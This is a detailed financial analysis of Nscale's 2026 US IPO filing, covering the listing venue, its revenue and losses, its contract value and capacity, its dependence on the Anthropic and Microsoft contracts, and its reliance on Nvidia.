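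Nscale is filing as a domestic company, so it faces stricter disclosure rules. It will have to report every quarter under American accounting rules, announce major events within days and publish details of its top executives' pay. Payne received £17.2 million in 2025, according to The Week. Nscale has late building projects and two dominant customers, and with quarterly reports shareholders will learn of any trouble sooner, leaving the company less time to fix it first.

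Nscale will still be an English company after filing the form, so English company law will govern its directors' duties and its shareholders' votes. That law also bars a private company from offering shares to the public, so before the sale Nscale Limited will have to become a public limited company (plc) or put a plc above it as its parent company.

It is unclear whether Nscale had to use Form S-1 or chose to. A foreign company loses the lighter treatment if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and it meets one of three other conditions: most of its directors or executives are US citizens or residents, most of its assets are in the United States, or it runs its business mainly from there. Aker, which is Norwegian, was due to hold about 27 per cent of the shares after the March deal, so Americans would need roughly two-thirds of the rest to hold a majority. That is possible,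 since many of Nscale's backers are American funds, but Nvidia's shares would not count because, according to 杨, they carry no votes.

A company that qualifies for the lighter rules can choose to follow the domestic ones instead. One reason to do so is that S&P expects companies in its main American indices to file the domestic annual report. Another is that investors can compare Nscale with CoreWeave more easily if both publish the same kind of accounts every quarter. Both reasons would fit Nscale's wish to reach specialist American investors, but nobody at the company has confirmed that either was a factor.

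### The British response

Koopman described the decision as another blow to London's efforts to keep its fastest-growing technology companies. BCLP's *The American dream or England's green and pleasant land* recounts that Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, had chosen Nasdaq even though Rishi Sunak had courted it for London. Norman reported that since 2023 seven UK-based companies have held their IPOs overseas and another seven large ones have moved existing listings.

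London is losing companies to takeovers as well as to New York. According to *The London Stock Exchange is shrinking* (Lyon, 2026), more than 30 companies had left the main market or were about to by August 2026, overwhelmingly because foreign companies or investors were buying them. Dame Julia Hoggett, the exchange's chief executive, told Lyon that people should not "talk ourselves down". She said this a month before Nscale filed, so she was defending London in general. But London needs new listings to replace the companies it loses, and Nscale's would have been by far the largest in years.

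City advisers had already warned that more blue-chip companies would disappear without urgent government action (Lyon, 2026, *Fresh stock market raid sparks clarion call for action*). Before the first Budget of Andy Burnham's government, capital-markets experts urged the chancellor to scrap taxes on investors (Law360, *Chancellor Urged To Cut Taxes On Investors To Revive LSE*).

Nscale's choice of New York was particularly awkward for the government, which had promoted the company as a home-grown success. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said it could become Britain's national champion in AI infrastructure, according to 证券时报. If Nscale keeps its promise, its parent company and British jobs will stay in Britain. The loss would then fall mainly on London's banks, brokers and exchange, which would miss out on much of the business that a large listed company brings.

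### The case for London

London's listing rules would have been a serious obstacle a few years ago. Until 2024 a company normally needed three years of accounts for a premium listing, the category that gave access to the FTSE 100, and Nscale had existed for barely two. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, dropped that requirement in July 2024 when it merged the main categories for company shares. It also stopped requiring shareholder votes on most large acquisitions, so Nscale could have bought another company like Anyscale without a vote.

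Since a further reform in January 2026, a London-listed company can issue new shares worth up to 75 per cent of its existing share capital without publishing a full prospectus, which suits a company that expects to keep raising money. Nscale would also have stood out more in London, where funds wanting a large AI infrastructure company would have had few alternatives. Bird & Bird puts Britain's dedicated investment capital at $470 billion, the largest such pool in Europe; $3 billion is less than 1 per cent of that.

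But those investors would have had to invest a large sum in a young, loss-making company in an industry that few of them had followed closely. Looser listing rules do not solve that problem. Law360's *AIM Needs More Than Rule Reform To Encourage Cos. To List* reports that applications rose when the London Stock Exchange relaxed the requirements for AIM, its junior market, but lawyers argued that AIM could compete with foreign exchanges only with a steady flow of investors' cash. Nscale also needs investors' cash, on a much larger scale. London's rules would have let it list, but New York offered a better chance of finding buyers for its first share sale and later ones.

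## 18 September 2026: revenue, losses and capacity in the prospectus

Nscale's public filing gave outsiders their first detailed look at how much the company earns and spends. It contains audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 and interim results for the first half of 2026. Companies normally have to show three audited years, but Nscale can show two because it counts as an "emerging growth company", Rijo reported.

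The accounts cover slightly more than the business Nscale is promoting to investors. In May 2026 the company reorganised so that one parent, Nscale Limited, owns both the data-centre group and Arkon Energy, the mining company the group came from. This may explain how it reported $19.1 million of revenue for 2024, when Nscale existed for only seven months.

### Revenue from Portugal and Norway

Nscale's revenue rose to $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, from $10.4 million a year earlier. The increase looks so large partly because Nscale had been earning very little. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 came in at about the same rate as in 2024, and revenue for all of 2025 was only $33.0 million. Revenue was about $37 million in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $100 million in the second, according to The Next Web.

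EconoTimes reported that Nscale attributes much of the increase to GPUs at sites in Portugal and Norway that started operating during those six months. A neocloud's revenue tends to rise in steps like this because the customer starts paying for a whole cluster at once. A cluster that opens in mid-February brings in revenue for half of the first quarter and all of the second, so some of the growth between those quarters would have happened even if Nscale had opened nothing in the spring.

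The Norwegian revenue must have come from Nscale's other GPUs in Norway, either at Glomfjord or in leased buildings, because Epoch AI found no buildings operating at the new Narvik campus in early July.

Nscale also became less dependent on a single customer. Its largest customer provided 52 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73 per cent in 2025, according to EconoTimes. Its other customers paid about $67 million in those six months, compared with about $9 million in all of 2025. This improvement may not last, because Microsoft and Anthropic have signed most of the contracts that Nscale has yet to deliver.

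### Spending $1.35 to earn a dollar

Nscale spent $189.6 million on the direct costs of providing its service in the first half, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Such costs normally include electricity, rent and the staff who run the sites. The figure excludes depreciation, the accounting charge for the falling value of the chips and buildings, which is usually one of a neocloud's biggest expenses.

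Direct costs were 67 cents per dollar of revenue in 2024 and 75 cents in the first half of 2025. They then jumped to $1.67 in the second half of 2025, calculated by subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year ones, most likely because Nscale was renting buildings and hiring people for clusters that were not yet generating revenue. If so, the ratio should keep falling as those clusters open, and it had already come down from its peak by the first half of 2026. But a mature neocloud needs direct costs far below its revenue, because it has to pay for its chips and service its debts out of what remains.

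### What the $1.02 billion loss consists of

Nscale reported an operating loss of about $492 million, less than half of its first-half loss. It also recorded about $457 million of fair-value losses. The table's remaining lines are calculated by subtraction.

| First half of 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 140.6 |
| Direct costs, excluding depreciation | −189.6 |
| Product and technology | −51.3 |
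| All other operating costs (by subtraction) | about −392 |
| **Operating loss** | **about −492** |
| Fair-value losses | about −457 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | about −71 |
| **Net loss** | **−1,020.1** |

The $392 million of other operating costs is surprisingly large. It has to include depreciation, but Nscale had only about 25,000 GPUs running by the end of August. If each GPU cost $50,000, including its share of the networking, and lasts five years, all 25,000 would lose $125 million of value in six months. The true figure should be lower because many of them started running partway through the period. On these assumptions, more than two-thirds of the $392 million went on other things, probably head-office salaries, shares given to staff, and fees to lawyers and bankers in a half-year when Nscale was raising money, buying a company and preparing to list.

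The fair-value losses arise much as Fenmark's loss on its convertible note did. Under US accounting rules, a company often has to treat a promise to deliver shares later as a debt and restate it at market value each quarter until it delivers them. Nscale's private-round valuation rose from about $3.1 billion in September 2025 to $14.6 billion in March 2026, so any such promise outstanding in between probably became much more expensive.

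Two such promises were outstanding at the start of 2026. One was the $433 million SAFE, which converted into shares in the March round. The other was Aker's earn-out, which could raise its stake from 9.3 to 12.2 per cent. Nscale also settled that in March. An extra 2.9 per cent of Nscale was worth about $90 million at the September price and more than $420 million at the March price. If Nscale carried the earn-out at market value, the earn-out could account for a large part of the $457 million, although some of the rise may have occurred in 2025.

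Other instruments must have contributed too, because Nscale had losses of this kind before either promise existed. According to Deutscher, its net loss for the first half of 2026 was nearly three times that of a year earlier, which puts the first-half 2025 loss at roughly $350 million. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2025 was $67.6 million. Most of the early 2025 loss therefore came from something other than operations, probably older notes or warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that gained value as Nscale did.

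Fair-value losses reflect real harm to the existing shareholders, even though no cash leaves the company. Aker received its extra shares at a price agreed when Nscale was worth far less, and everyone else now owns a smaller part of the company. But the losses are a poor guide to whether renting out GPUs is profitable, and a promise to issue shares stops producing them once the shares are issued.

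The remaining $71 million or so could include interest, tax, currency movements and the cost of arranging loans. Interest on money already borrowed was probably a small part of it, because Nscale had only $137.4 million of debt at the end of June.

### The third quarter

On 12 November Nscale amended its filing to add estimates for the nine months to 30 September. It warned that it had not finished closing its books and that the final figures could differ materially. EconoTimes reported that KPMG, Nscale's auditor, had neither audited nor reviewed the estimates. Subtracting the first-half figures from these estimates gives the third-quarter figures.

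| $ million | First half 2026 | Third quarter 2026 (by subtraction) | Nine months 2026 | Nine months 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 140.6 | 166.9 | 307.5 | 21.3 |
| Operating loss | about 492 | about 346 | 837.5 | 67.6 |
| Other losses | about 528 | about 326 | 854.4 | 365.7 |
| Net loss | 1,020.1 | 671.8 | 1,691.9 | 433.3 |

Nscale had more revenue in those three months than in the previous six, but its growth slowed. Revenue rose by about $63 million between the second quarter and the third, after rising by roughly $67 million between the first and the second. The latest rise was still about 60 per cent, but Nscale was adding a similar amount of revenue each quarter, and its plans require that amount to increase enormously.

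Nscale's operating loss grew more slowly than its revenue, falling from about $3.50 per dollar of revenue in the first half to about $2.07 in the third quarter. Operating costs rose from an average of $316 million a quarter in the first half to $512 million in the third quarter. If costs stayed at that level, Nscale would have to triple its third-quarter revenue to break even.

Operations accounted for 16 per cent of Nscale's net loss in the first nine months of 2025 and half of it in the same months of 2026. The loss could fairly be described as mostly an accounting effect in 2025, but no longer by autumn 2026.

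The $326 million of other losses in the third quarter is harder to explain, because Nscale had settled the SAFE and the earn-out in March. It borrowed heavily during the summer and had $5.5 billion of debt by the end of September (Dina 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). Even if it had owed all of that for the whole quarter at 10 per cent, the interest would have been about $138 million. So there were probably more fair-value losses, perhaps on instruments connected with the convertible notes it issued in September.

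If Nscale carries those notes at market value, a high share price after the listing would produce another big loss, and a disappointing one could produce a gain.

The revenue looks less impressive beside Nscale's own forecast. In documents for its March fundraising, the company predicted revenue of $1.5 billion for 2026, according to The Information's *Nscale Crashes the Big Leagues of Data Center Developers*. To reach that, it would need to earn about $1.2 billion in the fourth quarter, seven times what it earned in the third. It will almost certainly fall far short. The delays in Norway and Britain are probably one reason, since they leave those sites less time to earn revenue in 2026.

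### What the $103.4 billion counts

Nscale's most quoted number is its total contract value, which was $103.4 billion on 31 August and counts every contract for its full life. Nscale divides the total into "active" contracts, for capacity in service, and signed contracts for capacity it has yet to deliver.

| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Capacity, active and signed | GPUs, active and signed |
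|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | – | – |
| Early August 2026 | – | about $51 billion | 831 MW | about 289,000 |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 1.37 GW | 461,000 |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | – | – |

The total value of Nscale's contracts rose by $65.4 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's contracts, agreed in August and worth up to $44.6 billion, account for more than two-thirds of the increase and exceed the value of all the contracts Nscale had at the end of 2025.

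The active column is smaller but a better guide to the near future. It more than doubled between the end of August and the amended filing of 12 November, whose figures Dina reported, while the total barely changed. Nscale was therefore turning signed contracts into working ones, and its fourth-quarter revenue should be noticeably higher than its third. Still, only 6 per cent of the total was active by then, up from about 1 per cent at the end of 2025.

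Some accounts of the filing also quote a backlog of $56.4 billion. Companies usually use "backlog" to mean future revenue from contracts firm enough to satisfy accounting rules. It can leave out what customers have already paid, optional extensions, and contracts that depend on major conditions, so it is often smaller than total contract value.

Timing may be a simpler explanation for the $47.0 billion gap. In August Nscale signed contracts with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion, which would explain nearly all of the gap if the backlog is a figure for 30 June, when the half-year accounts end. However, in early August Nscale was telling investors that it had about $51 billion of contracts, which is less than this supposed June backlog. The $51 billion may already have been out of date, or the backlog may be a later figure that includes some of Anthropic's payments and leaves out others.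 In either case the two numbers overlap heavily, so adding them together would double-count much of the contract value.

### Why it is not a revenue forecast

The contracts last 5.7 years on average, which works out at about $18 billion a year, according to The Energy Mag. Nscale showed investors that annual figure as an illustration, not as guidance. Annual revenue would reach it only if every contract were running at full capacity at the same time. The contracts start on different dates, so some of the early ones may end before the last ones begin.

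Nscale's active contracts give a more realistic idea of what it might earn soon. Spread over 5.7 years, the $6.4 billion that was active in November would bring in about $1.1 billion a year. That is probably too low, because the same method applied to the August figure gives about $460 million a year, and Nscale was already earning at a rate of about $670 million a year in the third quarter. The active contracts may be shorter than average, at around four years, in which case $6.4 billion implies roughly $1.6 billion a year. Annual revenue of $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion would be much more than in 2025, but less than a tenth of $18 billion.

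Nscale must also deliver before it can be paid, even under take-or-pay contracts. EconoTimes reported that when Nscale filed in September, it had no binding commitments for the financing it said it needed for the Anthropic contracts.

A late delivery can push revenue into a later year. It could also mean that Nscale never receives part of the $103.4 billion, because customers often negotiate the right to cancel if a supplier is late enough.

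In its March documents, Nscale forecast revenue of $30 billion for 2027, according to The Information. Its contracts at the end of 2025 totalled only $38.0 billion, spread over several years. The far larger set of contracts it had by August would not bring in $30 billion in a single year even with every data centre finished.

### 55 megawatts running

At the end of August Nscale had 7 MW of computing capacity running in its own data centres and 48 MW in leased ones, according to ServerNews' *Британский необлачный провайдер Nscale подал заявку на IPO в США* (2026). The combined 55 MW was 4 per cent of the 1.37 GW that customers had contracted for. The roughly 25,000 GPUs in service were 5.4 per cent of the 461,000 on Nscale's books.

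Reports on these figures contain several small errors. Deutscher describes the 461,000 GPUs as additional to the 25,000, but Nscale's phrase "active and contracted" covers both, so about 436,000 remain to be delivered. In August, The Next Web gave Nscale's capacity as 831 MW "today". That figure must also have included contracted capacity, because 25,000 GPUs could not use nearly that much power.

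ServerNews counts all five working sites as Nscale's own, while Deutscher reports that four of them are colocation buildings. Deutscher's version fits the numbers better, with 7 MW at the one site Nscale owns and 48 MW across the other four. If the site it owns is Glomfjord, less than a quarter of the 30 MW available there in March was serving AI customers by the end of August. Deutscher puts the five sites in Norway, Portugal and Ireland, but Ireland is probably a mistake for Iceland. When Nscale (2026) announced its February loan, it listed Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK as the places where it would install the GPUs.

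Nscale is working on 11 more projects, including a 200 MW data centre in Ward County, Texas. The projects have to supply about 1.3 GW for contracts worth about $101 billion. To have all of that running by the end of 2028, Nscale would have to open about 47 MW every month from September 2026, after taking more than two years to reach 55 MW.

Contracts at Nscale's working sites are worth about $47 million per megawatt, compared with about $77 million for signed contracts on unbuilt capacity. Longer terms and newer chips probably each explain part of the difference. By early August, two-thirds of the GPUs on Nscale's books were Nvidia's Vera Rubin models, which are more powerful than the previous generation. Most of Nscale's future revenue depends on larger sites and newer hardware, so its experience with its present clusters will be only partly useful.

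### The 10 GW pipeline

Nscale also says it has more than 10 GW of power in its pipeline. This is its loosest capacity figure. EconoTimes described it as potential power for development across sites that Nscale owns or controls long term, plus its agreements to buy electricity. The figure can include power that no customer has signed for, and much of the generating equipment does not exist yet. About 8 GW would come from Monarch, and Nscale does not expect the site to reach that level until 2031.

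The 10 GW pipeline also counts total power, while the 1.37 GW counts only computing. A data centre needs electricity for cooling and other equipment as well as for its computers, and a site with its own power plant needs spare generators. At Monarch, Nscale plans a 2 GW power plant for 1.35 GW of computing. At that ratio, 10 GW of power would support a little under 7 GW of computing. The pipeline is still valuable because other developers wait a long time for a grid connection, but Nscale would have to find customers and money before it could build at these sites.

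### The argument over the unbuilt sites

The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* objects to Nscale's valuation mainly because of its unbuilt capacity. The article calls Nscale a "puny" newcomer among neoclouds but acknowledges its fast growth and large backlog. The $35 billion in the headline was the top of the reported target range, and no public investor has bought shares at that valuation.

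The numbers mostly support this criticism. A $35 billion valuation would be about 52 times Nscale's annualised third-quarter revenue. The 55 MW running in August could justify only a small part of that valuation, so investors would be paying almost entirely for data centres that Nscale has yet to finish, even at a much lower price.

US rules restrict what a company can say publicly while it prepares to sell shares, so the prospectus is Nscale's main place to make its case. In it, Nscale argues that its profit margins will settle at a higher level once its contracted systems are fully in service. ServerNews reported that costs such as design should stay roughly flat as revenue grows. The operating loss shrank relative to revenue in the third quarter, which gives some support to Nscale's argument.

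But unlike design costs, most of a neocloud's costs rise with each new site, which needs its own chips, electricity and maintenance. Nscale will have to start paying for many of these before the customer starts paying Nscale. Spreading head-office costs over more data centres will help only if each data centre makes money by itself. Nscale's direct costs still exceeded its revenue in the first half of 2026, so it had yet to show that its sites could make money as a group.

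## The Anthropic and Microsoft contracts disclosed in the prospectus

Nscale's future income depends mostly on two customers. Its prospectus lists agreements worth up to $44.6 billion with Anthropic and up to $43.8 billion with Microsoft, which leaves $15.0 billion of the $103.4 billion total for other customers. The Anthropic contract covers one campus that Nscale has yet to build, while the Microsoft contract covers sites in four countries, and some of its chips are probably running already.

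### Anthropic's four agreements

In August, Aker disclosed in a regulatory announcement that Nscale had won a contract worth roughly $45 billion at Monarch. Reuters named Anthropic as the customer, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale confirmed the name in its filing in September. In October, Anthropic described extensive commitments to Nscale in the prospectus for its own planned listing, according to Resvoll's *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (2026).

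The companies signed four agreements on 25 August, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). Together, the agreements give Anthropic about 460 MW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems for six years. Spread evenly over six years, the $44.6 billion comes to about $7.4 billion a year, or $620 million a month. Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about half that monthly amount.

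Anthropic's agreements are also expensive, at about $97 million per megawatt, compared with roughly $66 million for the rest of the capacity Nscale had signed but not delivered at the end of August. Some of the difference is because Vera Rubin chips do more work per unit of electricity than older ones. Anthropic may also be paying extra because Monarch will have its own power, when few large sites have spare power.

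Anthropic has taken the first of three buildings that should together support 1.35 GW of computing, Data Centre Review reported. Some reports give the impression that Anthropic has ordered 2 GW, but that is the capacity of the power plant for all three buildings, which Nscale plans to have working by the first half of 2028.

### What "up to" means

Nscale would collect the maximum of $44.6 billion only if it delivered every chip and kept the whole cluster available for the full term. EconoTimes reported that, according to the filing, the sums Nscale expects to collect depend on delivery and service availability.

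The amount could shrink if Nscale delivers capacity late or not at all. Suppose, hypothetically, that Nscale hands over the 460 MW in four equal blocks, each worth about $11.2 billion over six years, or $155 million a month. If the last block arrives a year late and its six years start on arrival, Nscale still collects all the money, but a year later. If the contract has a fixed end date, the delay costs Nscale nearly $1.9 billion. If the block never arrives, Nscale loses the whole $11.2 billion.

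The term of one of the four agreements starts when Anthropic accepts each block. Acceptance matters because a cluster can have power and all its chips and still not work properly as one machine. A networking fault could leave thousands of GPUs idle while Nscale looks for the cause, and Anthropic would owe nothing for that block in the meantime.

The cluster's availability matters for the rest of the term. If a tenth of the finished cluster were unavailable for a month and payments fell in proportion, Nscale would lose about $62 million. The actual formula could be harsher or more lenient. Many computing contracts allow a small amount of downtime before they reduce the bill.

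No payments are likely before 2028, then, unless Nscale finishes part of the building early or Anthropic pays something in advance.

### Anthropic's right to terminate

Anthropic can terminate if Nscale fails to obtain financing or does not bring the project into service on time, 东方财富网 reported, citing the filing. 李 writes in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that the agreements also contain specific milestones and strict uptime standards. Anthropic may also be able to leave if Nscale fails to meet those.

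Neither article gives the date by which Nscale must have its financing. It probably falls well before 2028, since Anthropic would want enough warning to find capacity elsewhere. A listing in March 2027 would help little if Nscale had to show Anthropic its financing in January, but it could come in time for a summer deadline.

The financing condition would let Anthropic leave before Nscale has spent much on the building. Termination for lateness would hurt Nscale far more, because by then it might have paid for a power plant, a building and some of the chips. It would own these and could look for another tenant, but it would still have to repay its lenders.

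The standards for continuous supply are unusually important at Monarch because, Deutscher reported, the campus will get all its electricity from its own power plant. Most data centres use the public grid and keep generators for emergencies. At Monarch, a problem with the gas or the plant's controls could stop Anthropic's computers and count against Nscale under the contract.

Nscale also depends on Nvidia to deliver on time. The company conceded in its prospectus that, despite its close relationship with Nvidia, it still faces supply-chain risk and could receive the newest chips late, 李 reported. Unless the contract excuses delays by suppliers, a late shipment from Nvidia would bring Nscale closer to losing its largest customer.

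### What Microsoft has ordered

Microsoft's $43.8 billion covers several agreements, which run until 2033. The best known is an October 2025 order for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, the generation before Vera Rubin. Microsoft has since ordered Rubin chips for Narvik and for Sines in Portugal.

Nscale divided the GB300 order among four sites when it announced the deal. The table adds the later Rubin orders.

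| Site | GPUs for Microsoft | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | About 104,000 GB300 | Not among Nscale's five working sites in September 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | About 52,000 GB300 and more than 30,000 Rubin | No building operating in July; Rubin chips due in 2027 |
| Loughton, England | About 23,000 GB300 | Not open; Microsoft has reportedly withdrawn |
| Sines, Portugal | About 12,600 GB300 and more than 66,000 Rubin | Nscale's GPUs in Portugal started work in the first half of 2026 |

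Sines is therefore the only one of the four sites where Microsoft was probably using chips by the summer. If all 12,600 of Microsoft's GB300s there were running, they made up about half of the 25,000 GPUs Nscale had in service at the end of August. Those 12,600 were only about 6 per cent of Microsoft's GB300 order.

More than half of the chips in the order are going to Texas, to a site that Nscale leases from Ionic Digital, a bitcoin-mining company, according to the research firm Sacra. The site is almost certainly the Ward County project, one of 11 that Nscale had under way in September. Sacra describes it as operating at 240 MW, but this must refer to its power supply, because Nscale had only 55 MW of computing running across all its sites at the end of August.

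Nscale originally expected to deliver the Texas chips within 12 to 18 months, so the site would not be late by that estimate until after about April 2027. The value of its active contracts rose by $3.8 billion between the end of August and 12 November, which probably means a large cluster opened in those weeks, possibly in Texas.

Microsoft also has an option on another 700 MW there from late 2027, Sacra reported. The option would be worth a lot to Nscale if Microsoft used it, since 700 MW is more than half the computing capacity Nscale had contracted for by August. But Microsoft has no obligation to take the capacity, so investors can't count on it.

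### Dell's part

Nscale is working with Dell, which is to supply equipment for the GB300 order. Nvidia makes the processors, but they must be built into servers, fitted with cooling and wiring, and delivered as complete racks ready to plug in at a data centre. A GB300 rack normally holds 72 GPUs, so 200,000 GPUs would fill nearly 2,800 racks.

Dell's involvement reduces the risk of problems with hardware delivery, since Dell has far more experience than Nscale of delivering hardware in large quantities. It does not help with the power and building problems that have caused most of the delays at Nscale's sites so far. Dell also owns shares in Nscale, having joined its Series B, so it stands to gain as both supplier and shareholder if the order goes ahead. Microsoft's contract for computing is with Nscale, and Nscale has to pay for the racks whether or not the site that will house them is ready.

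### If Microsoft's capacity is late

Much less is known about Microsoft's remedies for delay than about Anthropic's. 李 mentions milestones and supply standards only for Anthropic. When delivery is late, large computing contracts commonly let the customer withhold payment, claim a discount or compensation, and cancel the late part after a certain period. Microsoft had plenty of bargaining power when it signed, so it is unlikely to have accepted weaker protection than Anthropic.

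Microsoft's reported withdrawal from Loughton, where grid power is years away, also suggests that it will leave a site that is delayed long enough. It isn't clear how much of the $43.8 billion, if any, depended on Loughton. The site was due to receive about 12 per cent of the GB300s, so losing it would hurt, but Texas and Narvik are both much larger.

Because Microsoft's order is spread across several sites, Nscale can fail at one and still be paid for the others. The separate agreements also make it easier for Microsoft to drop one site without affecting the others. Anthropic's agreements all depend on one power plant, and a serious delay there could put the entire $44.6 billion at risk.

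### How concentrated the business is

Anthropic accounts for 43 per cent of Nscale's total contract value and Microsoft for 42 per cent. Nscale said in its prospectus that it gets the great majority of its revenue from a small number of customers, 李 reported.

The largest customer's share of revenue fell from 73 per cent in 2025 to 52 per cent in the first half of 2026, but the figures may not refer to the same customer. Nscale delivered very little in 2025, and Microsoft's chips in Portugal were not due to start until 2026. Microsoft may have become the largest customer as the previous one became less important.

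In early August, before the Anthropic agreements, Nscale reported about $51 billion of contracts in total. If that included Microsoft's $43.8 billion, Microsoft accounted for roughly 86 per cent. The Anthropic deal reduced Nscale's dependence on Microsoft but made it equally dependent on Anthropic. If Anthropic terminated its agreements, Microsoft's share of the remaining contracts would rise to about 74 per cent.

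Other neoclouds have the same weakness. Microsoft provided about 67 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, while Microsoft and Meta together provided about half of Nebius's, according to Bloomberg estimates that 李 cites. That makes Nscale fairly normal for its industry, but it is not very reassuring, because all three companies count Microsoft as a major customer. If Microsoft rented less, they would all look for new tenants at the same time, probably at lower prices.

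Nscale has at least one other sizeable customer besides Anthropic and Microsoft. The day before the Anthropic contract became public, Figure AI, which develops humanoid robots, committed to renting up to 100,000 GPUs, Deutscher reported. The firm commitment again seems to be well below the maximum. Nscale's count of active and contracted GPUs rose by about 172,000 during August. At the company's average of about 3 kilowatts per GPU, Anthropic's 460 MW would account for roughly 155,000 of them, leaving only a small part of Figure's 100,000.

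Nscale is also taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal. When a supplier invests in a young customer, the customer can use some of that money to pay the supplier rent, so the contract is weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary sale.

In October, Nscale and Anthropic were discussing a second deal, for another 460 MW at Monarch at about $45 billion, according to a CNBC report cited by EconoTimes. Neither company had announced an agreement by 20 October, and Nscale's total contract value of $105.8 billion on 12 November is too small to include one of that size. A second deal would worsen the customer concentration by raising Anthropic's share of total contract value to about 60 per cent.

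### Power, permits and construction at Monarch

The Next Web reported that Microsoft abandoned its letter of intent for Monarch during the summer. Anthropic has taken only the first building, so the other 890 MW of the first phase has no announced customer. The second Anthropic deal would fill about half of that capacity.

Stu Pann, a senior adviser to Nscale, told The Information that the small Caterpillar generators the company plans to use at Monarch already power oil rigs and other data centres. If roughly 1,000 of them supply 2 GW, each must produce about 2 MW. Nscale can therefore install them in batches, and would lose only about 0.1 per cent of the supply if one failed.

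Nscale also doesn't need all 1,000 generators to serve Anthropic. The first building would need about 680 MW, or about 340 generators, if its share of the power matches its share of the computing. Nscale would have to install about 18 a month from December 2026 to have those ready by the end of June 2028. Supplying the full 2 GW by then would require more than 50 a month. The smaller target looks achievable if the generators arrive as planned and Nscale can pay for them.

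Monarch does not need to wait for a grid connection, which has caused much trouble in Essex, but its gas supply is just as essential. The two nearby pipelines must carry enough spare gas for a very large power plant, and Nscale must connect to them before it can run the generators for long. Caterpillar declined to comment to The Information on its part in the project.

Nscale's clearest advantage in getting permits is state support. In March, Nscale described Monarch as the first state-certified utility grid in the United States built specifically for AI. A 2025 West Virginia law lets approved microgrids supply data centres outside the normal utility system and limits the power of local authorities to restrict them, which removes some common causes of delay. However, a gas-fired plant of this size still needs an air-quality permit, and neighbours can still object to noise and pollution.

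There is little public evidence of how far construction at Monarch has got. The timetable has not changed, and in December 东方财富网 was still reporting a target of up to 2 GW by the first half of 2028. But Nscale also kept its original date for Loughton until that date was only months away. Outsiders could check Nscale's claims about Narvik against satellite images. Similarly useful signs of progress at Monarch would be foundations, a gas connection and generators on the site.

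The schedule is demanding even if work is going well. Nscale has about 22 months between signing with Anthropic and the end of June 2028. The Narvik campus, which is much smaller and didn't need its own power plant, is already behind schedule. Nscale now has AIPCorp's energy staff, who know the Monarch site, but it has never built anything of this size. It still has to raise at least $30 billion.

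### How dependable the income is

The best argument for treating these contracts as dependable is that Microsoft can certainly pay, since it has one of the strongest balance sheets of any company. Once a cluster is working, the take-or-pay terms oblige Microsoft to keep paying over a long contract, even for capacity it doesn't use.

Lenders also seem to value the customer contracts. Nscale (2026) announced that at the end of August it closed about $3 billion of loans for Ward County and for a site in Madison, North Carolina, and that both loans received investment-grade ratings. A young company with losses this large would struggle to get such a rating on its own finances, so the rating agencies must have relied heavily on the contracts. In an article by The Information on AI data centres, one industry figure said that capital markets "will always have money" for projects with investment-grade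 customers.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, is more sceptical of the lenders. It argues that many still have only a basic understanding of the market for AI computing and "hide behind the shield" of a highly rated customer or guarantor. Prices in most GPU rental deals are private, so lenders also have little data for estimating what the chips would earn without the original customer. If that is right, the ratings mainly show that the customers can pay, and are weaker evidence that Nscale will finish its buildings on time.

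Take-or-pay terms cover only the capacity that Nscale has delivered, which was about 6 per cent of its contract value in November. Nscale still bore most of the risk of building the rest. The Information reported that Nebius has a contract requiring Meta to buy any GPUs that Nebius does not sell to others. A guarantee like that protects against weak demand, but Nscale's immediate difficulty is supply.

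Another problem is that the financing condition makes the contract and the loans depend on each other. Lenders want a signed customer before they provide the money, but Anthropic can leave if Nscale does not raise it. A lender to Monarch therefore has to consider whether Nscale can raise the rest of the $30 billion. If one large lender drops out, the contract becomes less secure and the other lenders have reason to hesitate.

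Anthropic is also most likely to use its termination rights when losing the contract would hurt Nscale most. If computing is still scarce in 2028, Anthropic will probably accept a few months' delay, since cancelling would leave it with fewer chips and a long search for more. If rents have fallen by then, a missed deadline would give Anthropic a chance to cancel or demand a lower price. If it cancelled, Nscale would have to look for another customer in the same weak market, with loans it had sized for the original rent.

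Anthropic has other suppliers. It has signed computing deals worth $50 billion with Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX, The Next Web reported, and has announced others with Google, Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices. These deals make it less dependent on Monarch but also add to its bills in 2028. Anthropic's ability to pay for everything it has ordered depends on its revenue continuing to grow very quickly, which makes it a riskier customer than Microsoft.

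For now, though, Anthropic seems to want more from Nscale. It was discussing the second deal in October, a month after Nscale disclosed that it had no committed financing for the first. Anthropic said earlier in the year that growing use of Claude was straining its infrastructure, according to EconoTimes, so it has a strong reason to accept a late project if the alternative is none. Nscale is therefore much more likely to keep the contract if Anthropic is still short of computing capacity when Monarch opens.

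## Nvidia as chip supplier, shareholder and lender

Nvidia makes the GPUs for both of Nscale's large contracts and already owns part of the company. In September 2026 it also agreed to provide convertible financing, and by late October it was discussing a guarantee for the debt on the Anthropic building. Nscale would struggle to replace this support.

### What Nvidia supplies

Anthropic and Microsoft have both ordered specific Nvidia models, so Nscale can't easily switch to another chipmaker if Nvidia delivers late or raises its prices. At the end of August, Nscale still had about 436,000 GPUs to deliver, presumably nearly all of them Nvidia's.

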